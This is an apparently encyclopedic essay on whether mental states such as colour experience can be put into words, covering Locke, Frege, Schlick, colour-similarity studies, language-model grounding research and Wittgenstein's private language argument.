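# Whether some mental states cannot be put into words, and what that would mean for the meaning of words

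## What it means for language to reach a mental state

Something is ineffable, or inexpressible, if it cannot be put into words. Mystics have said this of God and of their visions, some mathematicians have said it of truths about infinite sets, and nearly everyone has at some time said it of a taste, a smell or a feeling. Philosophers ask whether such claims can be true in principle. Since the 1950s, psychologists and linguists have studied a related but more modest question by measuring how easily speakers of a language can describe one experience compared with another. Much of the disagreement arises because "put into words" can mean several different things.

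Suppose a speaker is looking at a red door and tries to tell a listener over the telephone exactly which shade it is. "It's red" leaves many shades open, and "like a ripe tomato, only browner" narrows them down. If the speaker has a paint maker's chart, they can also give the number next to the matching sample, say 214.

The number *codes* the speaker's state, because the sentence "I am seeing shade 214" is true exactly when the speaker is in that state. But a listener without the chart learns hardly anything from it. *Conveying* a state means getting the hearer to identify it by any verbal means, including comparison and pointing. For this listener, comparing the shade to a tomato conveys more than the number does. *Reproducing* a state is harder still, because the speaker's words alone must put the hearer in the same kind of state. A worker in the paint maker's warehouse who has been blind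 from birth can hear "214" and send the right tin. The speaker has then coded the shade and conveyed it, but has not given the worker an experience of red.

Words can also reproduce a mental state without coding it. A well-told ghost story may make its audience as uneasy as the teller, even if no sentence in it is about unease.

Everyday talk of being lost for words often fails to distinguish these achievements. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality*, considers the remark "I can't tell you how happy I am to see you!" Asking how happy the speaker is would miss the point, since "maximally happy" would describe the degree perfectly well. The words fail to make the hearer feel the happiness. Hofweber compares this to the failure of words to get someone a seat on the last flight to Raleigh, which is a limit on what words can bring about, not on what they can describe. He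 is right about description, but people who say that nobody else can know what their grief is like are usually complaining that words can't reproduce it in others, and a perfect description would not answer that complaint.

### Some basic vocabulary

Many mental states are about something. Wondering where the car keys are, for example, is about the keys. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds to be about, or to represent, things, properties and states of affairs. The word has no special connection with intending to do something.

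The *content* of a mental state is how it represents the world as being. If one person believes that the keys are on the kitchen table and another believes that the same keys are in the car, their beliefs are about the same thing but differ in content.

*Phenomenal character* is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as the way coffee smells to a person.

A *concept* is a component of thought that a thinker can reuse and combine with others. Gäb (2020), in *Ineffability*, uses the example of a lemon. The word "lemon" applies to any past, present or future lemon, and nobody can use it that way without grasping what makes something a lemon. The same concept is part of the thought that lemons are yellow and the thought that the shop has run out of them.

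The speaker's experience of the door involves all four. It is about the door, it represents the door as having a certain colour, and there is something it is like to have it. The speaker surely has the concept of red, but perhaps not a concept of this exact shade.

### Coding, and the case of Yélî Dnye

Coding is the strictest of the three achievements defined here. Levinson and Majid's *Differential Ineffability and the Senses* gives a truth-conditional test for it, one based on when a sentence would be true. A sensation or state of affairs S is codable in a language L if and only if L contains some expression E that is true, or satisfied, when and only when S obtains. English codes blue because "this is blue" is true if and only if the indicated thing is blue.

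Codability in this sense is either present or absent, but psychologists have also used graded measures. In 1954 Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg combined the length of a description, the time a speaker takes to produce it, and how far speakers agree with one another and with their own later descriptions. In 1964 Lantz and Stefflre had one person describe a colour and another try to pick it out of an array, which comes close to measuring how well speakers convey a colour.

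Speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, can convey a colour that their language does not code. Yélî Dnye has no word for "colour" and no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black. *Yélî Dnye and the theory of basic color terms* (Levinson 2000), the original field study, presented this as evidence against the theory that every language divides up the whole range of colours and names all the parts. To convey blue, a speaker has to say something like "it has a surface appearance similar to the shallow sea over sand", or hold up a purple fruit and say that the thing looks a bit like that. Levinson and Majid point out that the hearer then has to guess a good deal, such as how shallow the sea is and whether the speaker means the colour or the texture. If the hearer guesses blue, the speaker has conveyed it, even though Yélî Dnye has no expression that is true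 of blue things and only of them.

The phrase about the sea does not count as such an expression because no convention ties it to blue. It is a fresh simile, which each hearer has to work out. If speakers used it often enough for its meaning to become fixed, it would become a colour term, as the name of a fruit did in the case of the English word "orange". Whether a language codes something can therefore change over time.

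For this reason Levinson and Majid call a state *weakly* inexpressible in a language if that language, as it stands at a given time, cannot code it. Blue is weakly inexpressible in Yélî Dnye. A state is *strongly* inexpressible if no language can code it. "No language" can refer to the languages people have actually spoken, every language humans could speak, or every possible language, including artificial ones.

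A claim that something is inexpressible is harder to support the more languages it covers. Kukla (2005), in *Ineffability and Philosophy*, notes that a bilingual speaker can testify that a sentence in one language has no equivalent in the other, which is decent evidence for weak inexpressibility. Nobody can testify in this way about all human languages, since the witness would need a non-human language to express the missing fact, so Kukla has to imagine extraterrestrials who have learned human languages. Sharfstein (2006), in a review also titled *Ineffability and Philosophy*, reports that Kukla considers belief in the weaker kinds of inexpressibility reasonable and the strongest kinds still speculative.

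A fact can take too long to state and still be expressible in the sense that matters here. Hofweber's example is the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. No one could live long enough to state all these distances, but any speaker could state the distance for any single pair, and the full statement would just be a very long list of these.

Gäb distinguishes weak from strong inexpressibility differently, calling a proposition weakly inexpressible when a language lacks a sign for it and strongly inexpressible when the speaker's mind cannot form the concept needed to give any sign that meaning. Coining a word helps only with the weak kind. The two distinctions mostly agree about human beings, but Gäb's leaves open that a different sort of mind could say what humans cannot. Proving that a state is inexpressible for creatures with human concepts would therefore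 not prove that no possible language could code it.

Levinson and Majid observe that "lilac odour" can mean the odour that lilacs give off, however it smells to anyone, or the experience itself, whether or not lilacs caused it. "Red" has the same two uses, including when it describes the red door. "I am seeing shade 214" plainly codes that the speaker is seeing a surface of a certain colour. It is much less clear whether it also codes how that surface looks to the speaker, and much of the philosophical dispute is about this question.

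### Four reasons why words fail

When someone cannot find words for a mental state, the cause may be the state itself, the speaker's access to it, the language or the hearer.

Some mental states may have no content to express. A vague cheerfulness on a spring morning perhaps does not represent anything as being the case, although philosophers disagree about moods. If it does not, the cheerful person is not failing to state any truth. "I'm cheerful" reports the mood, and one can object only that it does not produce the same mood in the hearer. Mystics usually claim more than this. As Hofweber notes, they take their insights to be thoughts, which can be true or false, and not mere feelings. Their silence would leave something about the world unsaid only if the insights are thoughts.

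A state may also have content that the speaker's language system cannot access. People recognise a friend's face instantly but usually cannot list the features they recognised it by. Something in the brain must register the differences between faces, but not in a form the speaker can report. A larger vocabulary would not help, because the speaker would not know which of the new words to use. Kukla uses the term "unabducible" for a related condition, in which the language has a suitable sentence but the speaker never thinks of it.

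Missing vocabulary is the most familiar obstacle to expression and the easiest to fix. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, for example, lack the vocabulary to code blue. Gäb's *The paradox of ineffability* gives the example of telling someone in ancient Greek that your computer has just crashed. Because speakers can borrow or invent the words they need, such a gap establishes only weak inexpressibility.

Finally, the hearer may lack something that understanding requires. Sharfstein remarks that "I'm eating a mango" means little to a person who has never eaten one and has to imagine the taste from comparisons with other fruit. He concludes that partial inexpressibility is the rule for every experience that speaker and hearer do not share. Still, hearers can learn more from words alone than one might expect. Sharfstein quotes a blind man who, when asked to define "dazzle", described something so bright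 "that you can't see for a second", like a strong light coming on in a dark room, and then added a comparison with jewels. The man had learned what dazzling does to people who see and how the word connects with other words, but his answer does not show whether he had also learned what it is like to be dazzled.

A blind listener's inability to learn from words what seeing red is like shows primarily that speakers cannot reproduce the experience in that listener. It bears on whether language can code the experience only if there is some truth about seeing red that a person must see red to grasp.

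### Whether the claim refutes itself

An old objection holds that no experience can be inexpressible, because calling it inexpressible already says something about it. In Gäb's reconstruction of the version that the philosopher William Alston published in 1956, if an object is ineffable, then no predicate applies to it. But "ineffable" is a predicate, and the sentence "this object is ineffable" applies it to the object, so the object is not ineffable.

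The philosopher of religion John Hick tried to avoid the contradiction in calling God ineffable by dividing predicates into two classes. Substantial predicates, such as "is a person", describe what a thing is like in itself, while formal predicates, such as "can be referred to", do not. Hick held that only substantial predicates fail to apply to God. Kukla and Gäb both reject this solution for much the same reason. If we learn that no substantial description fits a thing's nature, we have learned something about its nature, and Hick gives no good reason to count "ineffable" as merely formal.

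Kukla and Gäb reply by changing what "ineffable" applies to. For Kukla, a mystical experience is as easy to describe as anything else. We can say that it is an experience, that it changed someone's life, or that Saint Teresa of Ávila reported it, but the mystic cannot state the content of the insight. Gäb similarly argues that "God is ineffable" is best understood as the claim that some propositions about God are beyond what human language can express. That claim is not itself one of those propositions, so it does not contradict itself. The same distinction applies outside religion. Daily Philosophy's *Ineffable Understanding* gives the example of feeling wind on one's face during a walk along a cliff, which anyone can mention but, the essay maintains, nobody can articulate.

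The reply requires giving up the claim that *nothing* can be said about God or about an experience. Mystics do sometimes make that claim, and Alston's argument still holds against it. Gäb answers that they mean something weaker, as shown by how much they go on to say.

A subtler form of the objection uses the definition of coding. Suppose a woman speaks a version of English with no colour words and has one wordless insight, which is that snow is white. Her neighbours can say "her insight is true". That sentence, it seems, is true if and only if snow is white. If so, their language codes the whiteness of snow without colour words. Any language could code any insight in the same way, so nothing anyone grasps would be inexpressible.

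Kukla answers that the match between the sentence and the snow is an accident. Had her insight been that grass is green, the same words would have been true because of the grass. The rules of the language tie the sentence to whatever she grasped, and only the facts about her tie it to snow. Kukla compares this to a box that contains nine marbles. The standard count of planets was also nine when Kukla wrote, but "the box contains nine marbles" is not a statement about planets.

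A person can refer to a mental state without being able to express its content. Suppose a speaker on the telephone has seen a red door and mentions "the shade I saw at noon." The phrase refers to that shade of red, but if the door had been green, the same phrase would have referred to a shade of green. It therefore doesn't express which shade the speaker saw, and a listener who hears nothing else can't tell.

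It is therefore coherent to say that a mental state is inexpressible, but this does not show that any state is. It remains open whether there are states that no language could code, as opposed to states for which some language does not yet have a word. The telephone call also raises a question about words. On a common view, words have content because speakers use them to pass on the content of their minds. If the listener in most conversations, as in this call, gets only part of what the speaker had in mind, what do the words mean?

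## Words as signs of private ideas, from Locke to Schlick

On one view, words mean what the speaker has in mind, even if the listener gets only part of it. The English philosopher John Locke defends this view in *Of Words*, a part of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690. He starts from the fact that nobody can see anyone else's thoughts. To share them, people need signs that others can perceive, and sounds serve best because people can make so many different ones so quickly. Locke argues that, strictly speaking, a word stands only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. He uses "idea" for anything a mind has before it when it thinks, from the look of yellow to the notion of frugality.

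Locke's main argument is that nobody can make a sound the sign of something they have no idea of. A child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold too. Someone else has noticed that the metal is heavy, a third person that it melts, and a fourth that a hammer can flatten it. All four say "gold", and each means by it only what they have noticed.

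Locke acknowledges that people do not usually think they are talking about their own ideas. He says they give their words a "secret reference" to the ideas of the people they are talking with, and also to things as they really are. They suppose that the hearer attaches the same idea to a word, since otherwise the two would be speaking different languages, but they rarely check.

The child and a goldsmith can each list what belongs to their idea of gold and discover that one list is longer. They can't do this for "blue", because the idea has no parts. Locke thought that people seldom make mistakes with such simple words, since they can compare their use with other people's by looking at the things around them. Elsewhere in the *Essay*, though, he imagines two men who use colour words in the same way but have different ideas. Because their sense organs differ, a violet produces in one man the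 idea that a marigold produces in the other, and vice versa. Both learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they sort flowers in the same way and can follow each other's instructions. Locke says they could never discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into the other's body to see what appears there.

If "blue" means the idea in the speaker's mind, these two men mean different things by it and cannot find this out. The same may be true of any two speakers. Locke guessed that people's ideas of colours are mostly very alike, and thought the question made little difference to knowledge or daily life.

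It is a problem for his theory, however, because Locke also holds that a speaker is intelligible only if his words call up the same ideas in the hearer. The two men would then be unintelligible to each other all their lives, even though each hands over a blue flower whenever the other asks for one. It is more natural to say that they understand each other and that "blue" does not mean the private idea. Locke comes close to this view himself when he writes that "blue" properly marks whatever in a violet lets us tell it from other things.

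### Frege on what two people can share

In his essay "The Thought" (1918), the German logician Gottlob Frege argues against the view that meanings are private. If stating Pythagoras' theorem expressed an idea, something that exists only in one person's mind, as a pain does, then each person would have their own theorem, and one person's could be true while another's was false. Two mathematicians who seemed to disagree would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in their own pocket. But mathematicians do contradict one another and work on a common science, so what the sentence expresses cannot be an idea in anybody's mind. Frege calls it a *thought*, by which he means something true or false that many people can grasp.

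The same reasoning applies to what people see. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, reconstructs Frege's example of two people looking at a tree. Their retinal images differ, so their visual impressions do too. If they had only these impressions, neither could contradict the other about where the tree stands, any more than a groan can contradict a sigh. They can contradict each other, so seeing the tree must involve more than having an impression.

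Frege placed thoughts in a "third realm", separate from both physical things and ideas. Many readers have found this hard to accept because it is unclear how a mind could grasp something outside space and time. Frege himself called the process mysterious. Rousse reads the third realm more modestly, as a way of describing the difference between asserting something and venting a feeling. On this reading, people grasp thoughts through their ability to use a language. The argument about the theorem holds on either reading, because it depends only on the fact that people can contradict one another.

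Frege's argument does not help with colour experience. He describes a walk on which he sees a strawberry among its leaves and a colour-blind companion cannot find it. He asks whether the companion sees the berry as green, the leaves as red, or both in some colour Frege has never seen, and says these questions are unanswerable and really nonsensical. Both walkers can use "red" to describe the strawberry. But if one of them used it for a private impression, it would apply only within that person's mind, because comparing two people's impressions would require having both in a single mind.

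Frege even allows that some thoughts cannot be shared. He thinks each person is aware of themselves in a way that nobody else can be. A wounded man who thinks "I am wounded" in this way has a thought that only he can grasp. To tell anyone about it, he must mean something different by "I", such as "the person now speaking to you". Frege's account explains how people can disagree about trees and theorems, but it leaves out what it is like to see red.

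### Schlick on structure and quality

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in his lectures "Form and Content" that words can convey something about colour experience. He prepared the lectures for publication in 1932 and 1933, and they now appear in his *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*. Schlick thought that speakers can describe how colours relate to one another, for instance by being more or less alike, but can only name the colours themselves, such as the green of a leaf as someone sees it. He called the relations "structure" and the colours that stand in them "content". Because "content" usually means what a mental state represents, "quality" is a safer word for what Schlick had in mind.

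To show that structure can be communicated, Schlick imagines meeting a being whose senses are nothing like human ones and wanting to tell it the number ten. He would try different stimuli until the being responded to one, then repeat that stimulus ten times. Even if each stimulus caused two impressions in the being, they would always come in pairs, so after a few exchanges it would treat each pair as a unit and count ten. This only requires that the same stimulus produce the same impression each time in the same circumstances. Schlick and the being could then exchange numbers even if their experiences had no quality in common.

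Schlick concludes that quality is inexpressible by definition, because anyone asked to explain to a blind person what green looks like will answer at once that it is impossible, without having tried. For him, to express a fact is to repeat its structure in another material, as a written sentence repeats in space the order that a spoken one has in time. Anything that is not structure therefore cannot be expressed. Even if Schlick could move his green into another mind, he would not have expressed it, because the other person would then have the green itself and not a description of it. (Schlick later called some of this wording "entirely misleading".) He adds that it is meaningless to say that two people's qualities are the same. On this view, Locke's story about the violet and the marigold does not describe a hidden difference between the two men, or anything else.

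Schlick's definition cannot settle so much, because it assumes that a sentence can express a fact only by sharing its structure. A sentence can code a state without resembling it, as "I am seeing shade 214" does. Schlick allows that "green" can name a quality. If it does, "I am seeing green" may be true exactly when the speaker's experience has that quality, and language codes the quality even though the hearer learns only about structure. Schlick's argument would then limit only what speakers can convey and reproduce. To extend it to coding, he would also have to claim that a name that communicates nothing means nothing, which does not follow from his definition.

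It is also unclear what makes the structure a structure of *experience*. Livingston (2002), in *Husserl and Schlick on the Logical Form of Experience*, discusses Schlick's long dispute with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl held that reflection can reveal necessary truths about experience. Schlick's example was that nothing is red and green all over at the same time. In 1930 he argued that this merely follows from the rules for using "red" and "green", so anyone who calls a dress both has failed to understand the words. Livingston objects that Schlick's conception of logic cannot explain why the rules of language should be so closely connected with the structure of experience. The objection seems right, because if the sentence about red and green states only a rule, it tells the hearer about English but not about how anything looks.

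A version of Schlick's distinction survives in the science of consciousness. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience *non-collatable* if no reasonable method can establish whether two subjects in an experiment both have it. Each subject can still label such aspects privately, and the subjects can compare how the aspects are related. Neither knows whether the other's "green" labels the same quality, but each can report whether green looks more like blue or more like red. Kleiner leaves open whether non-collatable aspects are fundamental or just a result of how the brain is designed. This is more cautious than Schlick's position, since a comparison nobody can make may still have a correct answer.

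### Swapping four colours

Whether a swap like Locke's would go unnoticed depends on the structure of the similarities among colours. Suppose Ann rates how alike four colours look to her, from 0 for completely different to 10 for identical. The numbers are invented.

| | Red | Green | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| **Green** | 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Yellow** | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
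| **Blue** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Ann rates red and green as equally similar to yellow, and as equally similar to blue. Suppose tomatoes look to Ben the way leaves look to Ann, and leaves look to him the way tomatoes look to her. Like everyone else, Ben learned to call tomatoes red. His ratings agree with Ann's in every cell, so no conversation about which colours are alike could reveal the difference. Of the 24 ways to assign the four experiences to the four names, only Ann's and Ben's produce this table. Exchanging yellow and blue, for example, would change red's score with yellow from 6 to 4.

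Now suppose the similarity of red and yellow is 7 instead of 6. When Ben compares a tomato with a lemon, he has the experiences that Ann has when she compares a leaf with a lemon, so he answers 6 where she answers 7. Any other rearrangement would be noticed too. Red and yellow are now the only pair with a score of 7, and green and yellow the only pair with a score of 6. Yellow belongs to both pairs, so a rearrangement that went unnoticed would have to leave yellow in place, and therefore red, green and blue as well.

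The altered table rules out any reshuffling of Ann's four experiences, but Ben could still have four experiences that Ann has never had and that resemble one another in the same pattern as hers.

### Newman's objection

Schlick describes structure as pure order, which is what would remain of a series of points in space or moments in time if one could remove everything spatial or temporal and keep only the logical properties of the relations. The mathematician Max Newman had already found a problem with a similar idea, Bertrand Russell's view that we learn from science only about the structure of the physical world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman argued that if we know only that some relation gives a set of things a certain structure, and not which relation it is, we know hardly more than how many things there are.

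Ann's table and four coins show why. If we pair each coin with a colour, in any order, and define the "kinship" of two coins as the score of the two colours paired with them, the coins have exactly the structure of Ann's colours. The same construction works in general. Let R be a relation on a set A, and let f pair the members of A one to one with the members of a set B. Define a relation R′ on B that holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. B then has the same structure under R′ as A has under R. So if Ann tells Ben only that *some* relation among her colour experiences has the pattern in the table, he learns little more than that she has four of them.

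The objection does not apply to the number ten, since pure structure does fix number. For colours, the obvious repair is to specify the relation. Ann's table records how alike the colours *look* to her, and two coins do not look more alike because someone has assigned them a 6. But then Ben has to know what Ann means by "look alike". If he knew only the logical properties of that relation, Newman's objection would apply again. So if talk about colour conveys the similarity structure of Ann's experience, it must also convey which relation is in question, and this contradicts Schlick's claim that people can communicate only structure.

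### Comparing people's colours

Human colour vision seems to be more like the altered table than the original. Palmer (1999), in *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint*, looked for rearrangements that would leave the relations among colours intact. Exchanging only blue and yellow fails, because the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so light and dark would have to change places too. Exchanging red and green works better, but it doesn't preserve colour categories. English speakers treat light red as a colour of its own, pink, but have no such category for light green. Brown and orange have no matching categories on the green side either.

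How much this proves depends on whether the categories belong to experience or only to vocabulary. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, for example, have no word for pink, and it would be odd if that alone made an undetectable swap possible for them. Palmer's "isomorphism constraint" is that behaviour can reveal experiences only up to isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves all their relations. So even ruling out swaps would not settle what anyone's experience is like. Someone with four unfamiliar experiences in the same pattern as Ann's would pass every behavioural test.

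Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*, carried out the four-colour exercise with 93 colours and real judgements. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of colours, and the team pooled the ratings into tables for different groups. An algorithm then matched the colours in one table with those in another without knowing which was which. It chose weights T(i,j), the share of colour i in the first table that it matched with colour j in the second, so as to make this sum as small as possible over all i, j, k and l:

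T(i,j) × T(k,l) × (D(i,k) − D′(j,l))²

D and D′ are the dissimilarities in the two tables. The sum is small when colours that look alike to one group are matched with colours that look alike to the other. Although there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings of 93 colours, the algorithm correctly aligned the colours of groups with ordinary colour vision, matching reds with reds. It could not align their colours with those of colour-blind people.

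The similarity structure of ordinary colour vision is therefore irregular enough to identify colours without their names. If red and green had been swapped for most people in one group in a way that changed their ratings, the algorithm should have matched their greens with the other group's reds. But averaging would hide a few such people, and the method could not detect someone whose experiences differed in quality from everyone else's but had the same pattern of similarities.

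Locke attributed his imagined swap to a difference in the sense organs. Researchers can use brain imaging to look for differences further along, in the visual cortex. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-scale color biases in the retinotopic functional architecture are region specific and shared across human brains*, used functional MRI to predict which colour a person was seeing. They trained their classifier only on colour responses from other people's brains. They compared brains using maps of which part of the visual field each patch of cortex responds to. The predictions succeeded in five visual areas (V1, V2, V3, hV4 and LO1), and each area had its own spatial pattern of colour responses that was similar across people.

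This is some evidence against widespread swaps, provided that people whose brains respond alike also have similar experiences. That assumption is reasonable, but the scans cannot test it. A test would require an independent way of comparing the experiences, which Locke thought impossible.

### What words carry without sight

Schlick's blind person cannot learn from words what green looks like, but words can teach them a lot about how green relates to other colours. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018), in *Colour Envisioned*, asked sighted people and people blind from birth to rate the similarity of colours from their names. The blind participants' ratings produced a map of colours much like the sighted participants' map, but varied more from person to person.

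Blind people also reason about colour much as sighted people do. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Aheimer, Montané Manrara and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented. Kim and colleagues point out that empiricists such as Locke expected blind people to be able to memorise facts, such as the colour of marigolds, but not to understand colour. It seems that isolated facts are easy to miss in conversation, but that blind people hear or can infer general principles about why things have the colours they do often enough to learn them.

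A blind person can still feel that a stove is hot or hear a car coming, and can use these experiences to make sense of what others say. A language model trained only on text has no senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of 4,442 concepts. The models matched the human ratings best on features unconnected with the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least on features connected with bodily action. Models also trained on images came closer to the human ratings on visual features. The models were several generations old by late 2026, so their failures do not establish a limit on what a model could learn from text.

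Other results suggest that text contains much sensory structure. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate similarities between colours, pitches, tastes and other stimuli. They recovered the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes keep rising but their names repeat every octave, from these ratings. One of the models, GPT-4, had also learned from images, but this gave it no special advantage on visual judgements. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) worked with models trained on text alone. When they told a model to "see" or "hear" what a text described, its internal representations became more like those of models trained on images or sounds.

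Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that verbal tests like these cannot also show what words leave out. When a researcher tests a text-only model, both the question and the answer have to be in words. Nobody can write such a test for something truly inexpressible, and a model could in principle learn from text to pass any test that somebody can write, perhaps by a quite different route from the one people take. Trott compares this to learning a map without knowing the territory. The argument applies equally to interviewing a blind person about colour. Success in such an interview shows that words convey colour's similarity structure, as Schlick thought, but does not show whether they convey anything else.

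### Whether there is more to experience than structure

People with red-green colour blindness can rate the similarity of colours much as others do without having similar experiences of them. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to judge the similarity of colours from samples and from names alone. Colour-blind participants' judgements departed from the usual colour circle when they looked at samples, but came much closer to it when they had only the names. They had evidently learned from other people that red and green are very different colours, although red and green samples did not look so different to them. Anyone who had only their ratings of the names could easily have concluded that they saw colours as others do.

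Some philosophers nevertheless hold that experience is nothing more than its structure. Lyre (2022) defends a view of this kind in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism*. On this view, what it is like to see red consists in how that experience relates to all the others a person can have. For example, it is quite similar to seeing orange and much less similar to seeing green. If Ann's and Ben's experiences matched in every one of these relations, they would have the same phenomenal character, and there would be no further fact about whether Ben's red was Ann's green.

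Structuralists can easily explain the colour-blind participants' ratings of colour names, since these can reflect what a person has heard about colours. The relations that matter to structuralists hold between experiences, and a person who cannot tell a red sample from a green one lacks some of those relations, whatever they have learned to say. The same answer applies to language models, whose ratings do not show that they have any colour experiences. Because the relations must hold between experiences, structuralism also does not imply that four coins with the right numbers would see red.

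Another difficulty is that musical notes also form a circle, since a scale returns to the same note an octave higher, but hearing a C is nothing like seeing red. Structuralists can answer that a single circle is too small a part of the structure to compare. Colours also vary in lightness and saturation, and they are related to sounds, feelings and everything else a person experiences.

Ann's first table is harder to explain. Red and green occupy the same position in it, because each scores 6 with yellow, 4 with blue and 1 with the other. If phenomenal character were just position in the structure, red and green should look the same to Ann, but they look almost completely different. Structuralists can point out that human colour space lacks this symmetry, as the work of Palmer and of Kawakita and colleagues suggests. But a creature with a symmetrical colour space seems possible, and it would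 still see two colours. Structuralists could also say that red and green differ because each is unlike the other. This explains why there are two colours in Ann's table, but not why one of them looks to her the way red does.

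## Wittgenstein and after: meaning without matching inner states

Under Schlick's definition, Ann's word "red" could still name a quality of her experience, even though nobody else can learn from her which quality it is. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to rule this out in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), arguing that no word can get its meaning from something only the speaker could know.

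Wittgenstein argues against the idea of a private language, which only its speaker could understand because its words refer to that speaker's private sensations. A secret code is not private in this sense, because other people can learn to read it. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of Samuel Pepys, who sometimes wrote his diary in a code that others eventually read. Locke's theory does seem to make every language private, because it ties each word to an idea that only the speaker can inspect.

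### A diary with one word in it

Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar each time he has it. The sensation must have no natural expression, unlike pain, which people express by crying. Otherwise other people could learn when "S" applies, just as adults teach a hurt child to say something in place of crying.

The diarist cannot define "S" in ordinary words, because then anyone who knew those words could understand it. He can only concentrate on the sensation while he writes the sign. For this to define "S", it must make him remember the connection between sign and sensation correctly in later entries. But when he next feels inclined to write "S", nothing distinguishes remembering correctly from seeming to. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," Wittgenstein writes, and he concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right"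 here. If no use of "S" can be right or wrong, the sign means nothing, even to the diarist.

Wittgenstein argues that the diarist cannot confirm one memory by checking it against another. Someone who is unsure when a train leaves may try to picture the page of the timetable. This helps only if the picture is accurate, which can be checked against the printed timetable. The diarist has only his memories to go on, so Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

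Wittgenstein next gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, an instrument shows his blood pressure rising, so he can now report a rise without the instrument. But it no longer matters whether he recognises the sensation correctly. If he had a different sensation each time and took it for the same one, his reports would be just as reliable. "S" now means something like "my blood pressure is rising", which anybody can learn, and the sensation's private nature plays no part in that meaning.

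The beetle in the box extends this to a whole community. Everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein says that if these people still have a use for the word "beetle", it is not the name of the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

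Coelho (2009) stresses in *The Private Language Argument* that Wittgenstein's example is conditional. If "pain" were a label for a private object, the object would not affect what the word means. Since pain obviously matters to what people say about pain, Wittgenstein concludes that "pain" is not a label of that kind.

### What the argument has to assume

Many early readers took the argument to be about bad memory. The diarist might misremember which sensation he called "S", and nobody could correct him. On this reading, the argument needs the premise that a word has meaning only if speakers can check their memory of its use against something other than memory.

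That premise would also make public words meaningless. Castañeda (1967), in *Private Language Problem*, imagines an English speaker who calls something red, and everyone else replies, "Not red but blue". To accept the correction, the speaker has to recognise the others' words and remember what "blue" means. If that memory also had to be checked, and so did the memory used to check it, and so on, no correction could be complete.

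Anthony Kenny rejected this reading. He argued that the problem is what "S" means, not whether today's sensation really is S, because the sign must have a meaning before an entry can be either true or false. Candlish and Wrisley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, think that even Kenny concedes too much, because he assumes that the diarist defined "S" on the first day and might later forget the definition. They doubt that anything happened that day that could count as defining a sign, and if nothing did, the diarist has no definition to remember or forget.

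Other readers emphasize the missing standard of correctness. Hans-Johann Glock, whom Law quotes, holds that rules are standards of correctness, and that someone must be able, at least in principle, to use a standard to tell correct from incorrect applications. Law offers the counterexample of a prisoner in solitary confinement who puts an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks, he wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has nothing to check it against, yet he has surely been following a rule all along.

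Glock could answer that a guard watching the cell could have compared the diary with the rats, so a check was possible in principle. The example would then be consistent with Glock's principle, but the prisoner followed his rule without any help from the guard. The principle doesn't explain why the mere possibility of a guard should matter, and a defender of private language has no reason to accept that it does.

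On a third reading, which Law attributes to Marie McGinn, naming something requires an existing practice. Suppose someone points at a pencil and says "tove". The word could mean pencil, yellow, wooden or this particular object, and only an established way of classifying things makes it clear which. The diarist's "S" is unclear in the same way, since it could stand for how the sensation feels, how strong it is or where in the body it seems to be. He can't even say that "S" names a sensation without borrowing the word "sensation" from a public language.

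This reading depends on the premise that nothing a person does alone, without such a practice, could determine what counts as the same thing again. Law objects that public language can't have begun with pointing and naming either, so it must have begun in some other way, and perhaps a single person could begin a private language in that way too. Wittgenstein describes another way, in which people train children by building on the children's natural reactions, but it requires a teacher and a sensation with outward signs, and the diarist has neither. Law can still ask why this should be the only other way, and the *Investigations* contains no proof that it is.

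### Ayer's castaway

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a famous objection in a 1954 symposium, "Can There Be a Private Language?". He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since infancy and invents words for the birds and plants he sees. Crusoe can rely only on his memory to check whether he is using a word as before. Ayer asked why memory should be good enough for naming birds but not for naming sensations.

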